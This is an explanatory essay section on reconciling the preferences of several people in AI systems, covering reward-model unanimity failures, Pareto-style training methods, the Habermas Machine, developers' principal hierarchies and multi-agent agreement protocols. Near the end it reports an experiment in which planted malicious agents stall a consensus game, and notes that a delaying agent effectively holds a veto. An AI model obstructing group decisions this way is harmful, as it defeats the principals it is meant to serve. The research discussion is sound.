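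Some work applies unanimity to principles instead of people. Some developers judge answers by a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If each principle counts as a voter, unanimity means that an answer that beats another on all three must get the higher reward. This guarantee is more useful than unanimity among people, since three principles will agree far more often than ten thousand people. But it protects people only to the extent that the principles protect them.

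### Larger models and real rankings

Real reward models are neural networks with more than two weights. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure also occurs with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. It occurs with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upward, too, if their parameters have a suitable upper limit. In each case they choose the model's size first and then construct answers on which it fails.

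The number of answers in the constructions grows quickly, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10, and from 27 for a network of width 2 to about 1.5 million for one of width 100. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but a developer with a large network and a modest set of comparisons can't tell from the theorem alone how often to expect problems.

A reward model can rank answers wrongly even when no annotators disagree. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with one annotator and a cap on the total size of the weights. She values the first feature at 0.2 and the second at 1, so she ranks three answers with features (1, 0), (−0.01, 0.01) and (0, 0) in that order. Her first answer differs from the others by about 1, while the other two differ by only 0.01. The capped reward model does best by putting nearly all its weight on the first feature, which puts the last two answers in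 the wrong order. Hollender and Kraiczy say that disagreement between annotators has the same effect as the cap, because it penalises large rewards in either direction.

They also found that unanimity is restored for linear rewards if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between answers evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Real data won't look like this, because annotators usually compare whatever answers a model has written. But developers can choose which comparisons to collect and how much each one counts, which may be easier than replacing the whole training method.

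Nasipuri and colleagues measured the failure on real rankings. They used data from an experiment in AI mediation by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. In each trial they drew 500 groups and described each statement by 768 numerical features. They compared the standard linear reward model with two of their own, and the table includes the better of those two.

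| Share of preferences reversed | Standard fitting | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The method adds a correction to each answer's linear reward, so that the corrected rewards respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as can be satisfied at once. It keeps the corrections small and penalises mistakes the linear reward makes on its own. The developer then discards the corrections, which exist only for answers already seen, and keeps the linear reward.

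Standard fitting got about one unanimous pair in 45 wrong, so the problem Ge and colleagues identified is uncommon on this data. Reversals of majority preferences were ten times as common. Both figures measure how well the rewards match the rankings used to fit them, and a method that matches those rankings more closely may not do better on new answers.

### Giving more weight to the people who lose

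Other researchers have changed what training maximises. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed *MaxMin-RLHF* in 2024. It fits a separate reward model to each group of like-minded annotators, then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group scores lowest.

For Nora and Sam's robot, this rule would draw option A with probability 1/7 and C otherwise, which gives each of them 8. But the rule depends on the units, like the weighted sum. Tripling Sam's numbers raises the probability of A to 3/5. In his original units, Sam then gets 4.8, less than the 5 he has under the status quo.

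The developer could fix this by subtracting each group's score for the present model from its score for the new one, then maximising the smallest gain. Keeping the present model gives every group a gain of zero, so no group would end up worse off if training found the true maximum. Sam would get 6.8 if his numbers were tripled. The change builds a Pareto constraint into the objective, but it protects groups rather than individuals and relies on each group's reward model being right.

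In *Policy Aggregation* (2024), Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia avoid the need for common units for people's rewards. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a many-dimensional convex shape, and each person's expected reward is linear across it. They score a policy for each person by the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies she likes less. With these scores, voting rules made for short lists of candidates, such as approval voting and the Borda count, can choose among infinitely many policies.

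Suppose the robot can only mix A and C. Nora prefers mixtures that give A more often, and Sam prefers those that give C more often, so a coin toss between A and C beats half of all mixtures for each of them. It is worth 13 to Nora and 5.5 to Sam. Tripling Sam's utilities would not change the choice. If A were worth 0 to Sam instead of 2, the rule would still choose the coin toss, and he would get 4.5. The rule also doesn't depend on the status quo, so the policy it chooses can be better for someone than half of the possible policies and still be worse than what they have now.

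### Methods that aim at a Pareto front

Many recent methods have "Pareto" in their names, but most of them balance qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, rather than the preferences of different people. A separate reward model scores each quality, and the *Pareto front* is the set of models that are Pareto-optimal by these scores.

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, look for training steps that raise all the scores together. For each word the model might write, the *advantage* on a given score measures how much better that word is than the model's usual choice. Their method replaces negative advantages with zero, then weights the scores to make the combined advantage as small as possible. For a single word with advantages of 0.5 and 2, all the weight goes to the first score. If any advantage is zero, the combined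 advantage is also zero, so training encourages the word only if it is better than the usual choice on every score.

If this worked exactly, the finished model would be a Pareto improvement on the starting model, as measured by the scores. He and Maghsudi prove that training approaches a point from which no small step improves every score. Such a point needn't be Pareto-optimal, because a larger change might still improve every score. They tested the method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with response length as one of the objectives.

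Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, think that training of this kind stops too early. Their method, *Pareto-Lenient Consensus*, lets one score fall for a while if the others gain enough. When a word is bad for objective k but good on balance for the rest, the method multiplies the penalty from k by

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{S/\tau}},$$

where S is the combined advantage for the other objectives and τ sets how quickly the leniency grows.

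Suppose a word has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for harmlessness, with equal weights and τ = 1. A weighted sum gives 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so training makes the word less likely. Pareto-Lenient Consensus multiplies the penalty by 0.54, which gives 0.5 − 0.40 = 0.10, so training makes the word more likely. So during training, the method protects the losing objective less than an ordinary weighted sum does. Tan and colleagues expect the leniency to fade as the possible gains run out, and prove under several assumptions that training converges.

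On an 8-billion-parameter model, Pareto-Lenient Consensus scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, with another language model as the judge. A rival method that combines the objectives' training signals scored 5.18 and 8.87. But on the harmlessness reward model used in training, Pareto-Lenient Consensus scored 0.18, while one of the models trained on a single objective scored 1.12. So the method found a better compromise than its rival, but a principal who cared only about harmlessness, as that reward model measures it, would have preferred the single-objective model.

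A third approach changes the training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that these data often contain pairs of answers that different objectives rank in opposite orders. They propose constructing new answers that are Pareto-optimal across the objectives, so that the training signals no longer conflict. Similarly, a mediator might look for a new option before asking anyone to give way.

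None of these methods guarantees a Pareto improvement for people. A developer could in principle give each principal a separate reward model and use those models as the objectives. He and Maghsudi's procedure would then come closest to satisfying the constraint, and Pareto-Lenient Consensus would deliberately relax it. With eight billion objectives, though, a procedure that any one of them can block would probably never make any change. Such a procedure might work well for a household robot with two owners, if the robot could learn what each of them wanted.

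### Statements that a group can endorse

In 2024, Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a mediator they built that handles disagreement by asking the people concerned. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule uses these predictions to select the drafts the group will see. The members rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the system then writes revised versions for a final vote.

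More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They chose the system's statements over ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the system's as clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterward. The main findings held again in a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

The design has two of the protections that reward training lacks. People judge the actual text, so a person's vote can correct a wrong prediction about her, and her criticism can change the next draft. But the voting rule picks a winner whether or not everybody accepts it, and a member who ranks the winning statement last has no veto and no baseline to fall back on.

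The rankings also show that members of a group usually disagreed about which of two statements was better, even though the statements were written to win the group's support. The error rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report imply that all five members agreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs. If they had ranked at random, they would have agreed on one pair in sixteen, so they shared some sense of which statements were better.

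Endorsing a statement is also easier than accepting a policy. People who disagree about a new tax can all endorse a paragraph that acknowledges its benefits and drawbacks, and still disagree about whether to pass it. The 56% preference is evidence that the system writes good summaries of common ground, but only weak evidence that it could settle a dispute in which somebody has to lose. The experiment tested a research system on political discussion and did not test an AI agent that goes on to act for the group.

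### What developers tell their assistants

Developers' published rules for deployed assistants settle most conflicts by rank. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the *operators* who build products on the model, and the users. They generally get trust in that order. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users, so a user can be worse off than she would be without the operator's instructions. But the operator may not turn Claude against her basic interests. For example, Claude should always tell her what it can't help with so that she can look elsewhere.

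Claude's approach combines a hierarchy with minimum protections for the weaker party. These protections cover a fixed list of interests, whereas a Pareto constraint would protect everything a person had under the baseline. They are also much easier to apply, because Claude can tell whether it has hidden a refusal without estimating anyone's utility.

The same document allows an operator to divide authority among users, so that one decides on a project's design and another on its budget. This is close to Sen's idea of giving each person some matters to decide alone. Claude should consider the interests of people who are not its principals, but it should not represent them. If it negotiates for a buyer, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the seller but should not argue the seller's case.

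OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, also ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one generally replaces the earlier. This works well when a single user changes her mind, but if Nora and Sam shared a conversation, whoever spoke last would decide, unless the developer had supplied another rule.

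Ranking the people an AI system serves does not settle disagreements between people of equal rank, which are the hardest cases. An operator can assign roles that give some people priority over others, as a company does with its staff, but a couple may not want this and two states would almost certainly refuse it.

### Agents that have to agree with one another

Each principal could instead send her own agent and let the agents work out a common decision. This works only if the agents can agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can agree on a number when none of them has a reason to prefer one number to another. Each of 4, 8 or 16 agents started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number to all the others, gave a reason, and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted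 to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

Groups of AI agents trying to agree on a number succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The smaller of the two models succeeded 15.8% of the time and the larger 67.4%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen, at 46.6% against 33.3%. With the larger model, telling the agents that some of them might be malicious cut success from 75.4% to 59.1%, though none of them were. When even one malicious agent was added to eight honest ones, success collapsed. Most failed runs never finished, and agents rarely agreed on a wrong number.

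Every agent could see all the opening numbers, so they would have agreed after one exchange if each had adopted the lowest. The agents were trying to cooperate but lacked a shared procedure. The experiment used two small models from one family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do much better. But greater ability won't necessarily remove the risk shown by the malicious agents. If a decision requires the agents to agree, one participant who only wants delay effectively has a veto, and the others may be unable to tell that participant from an honest one who is slow to be convinced.

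Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose such a procedure for agents with different principals. In their main example, two engineers, Alice and Bob, have coding agents with access to the same files. Alice's agent starts to repair a security fault in two of the files while Bob's starts to reorganise the same two and a third. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. Existing standards cover agents that use tools or assign tasks to subordinates, but not this case, so the agents may overwrite each other's work.

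Under the protocol, an agent announces what it intends to do and which resources it will touch before it does anything. A coordinator compares the announcements and reports any overlap to those involved, who can accept or dispute the report. If they can't resolve the conflict, they escalate it to an arbiter, who may be a human. If no decision is made within a time limit, the coordinator freezes the disputed resources and blocks changes to them. Every decision is recorded with the name of whoever made it, so each principal can check afterward what happened.

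The freeze acts as a baseline. While it lasts, either side can keep the files as they are by refusing to agree, as under a unanimity rule. How much that protects people depends on which of two modes they choose. In the first, an agent must get authorisation before it changes anything, so the freeze preserves the state both sides started from. In the second, an agent makes its change and reports it afterward. If Bob's agent has already reorganised the files when the conflict comes to light, the freeze preserves Bob's version, and Alice has to argue for undoing it. Qian and colleagues recommend the first mode when the agents belong to different organisations.

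The protocol has no Pareto constraint. An arbiter may decide entirely for one side, and the protocol does not compare the result with what either principal had before. It also doesn't specify how the coordinator should recognise a conflict. Overlapping files are easy to detect, but it is much harder to detect a change to one file that makes another engineer's work useless, and that kind of conflict may be more damaging.

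Qian and colleagues have released two working implementations and run seven demonstrations with Claude agents, including one in which three family members' agents planned a holiday together. A timed code review with three agents took 27.4 seconds in total with the protocol, compared with 131.8 seconds when the agents took turns and a human passed on the results. Coordination time fell from 68.7 to 3.0 seconds, accounting for about 66 of the 104 seconds saved. Most of the rest presumably came from the agents working at the same time.

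The designers ran these tests on their own protocol and measured speed rather than how satisfied each principal was with the outcome. A fast settlement could still favour whichever agent announced its plans first or argued more stubbornly. To test the constraint, researchers would have to record what each family member wanted from the holiday before the agents met, then ask whether any of them would rather have planned it without the agents.
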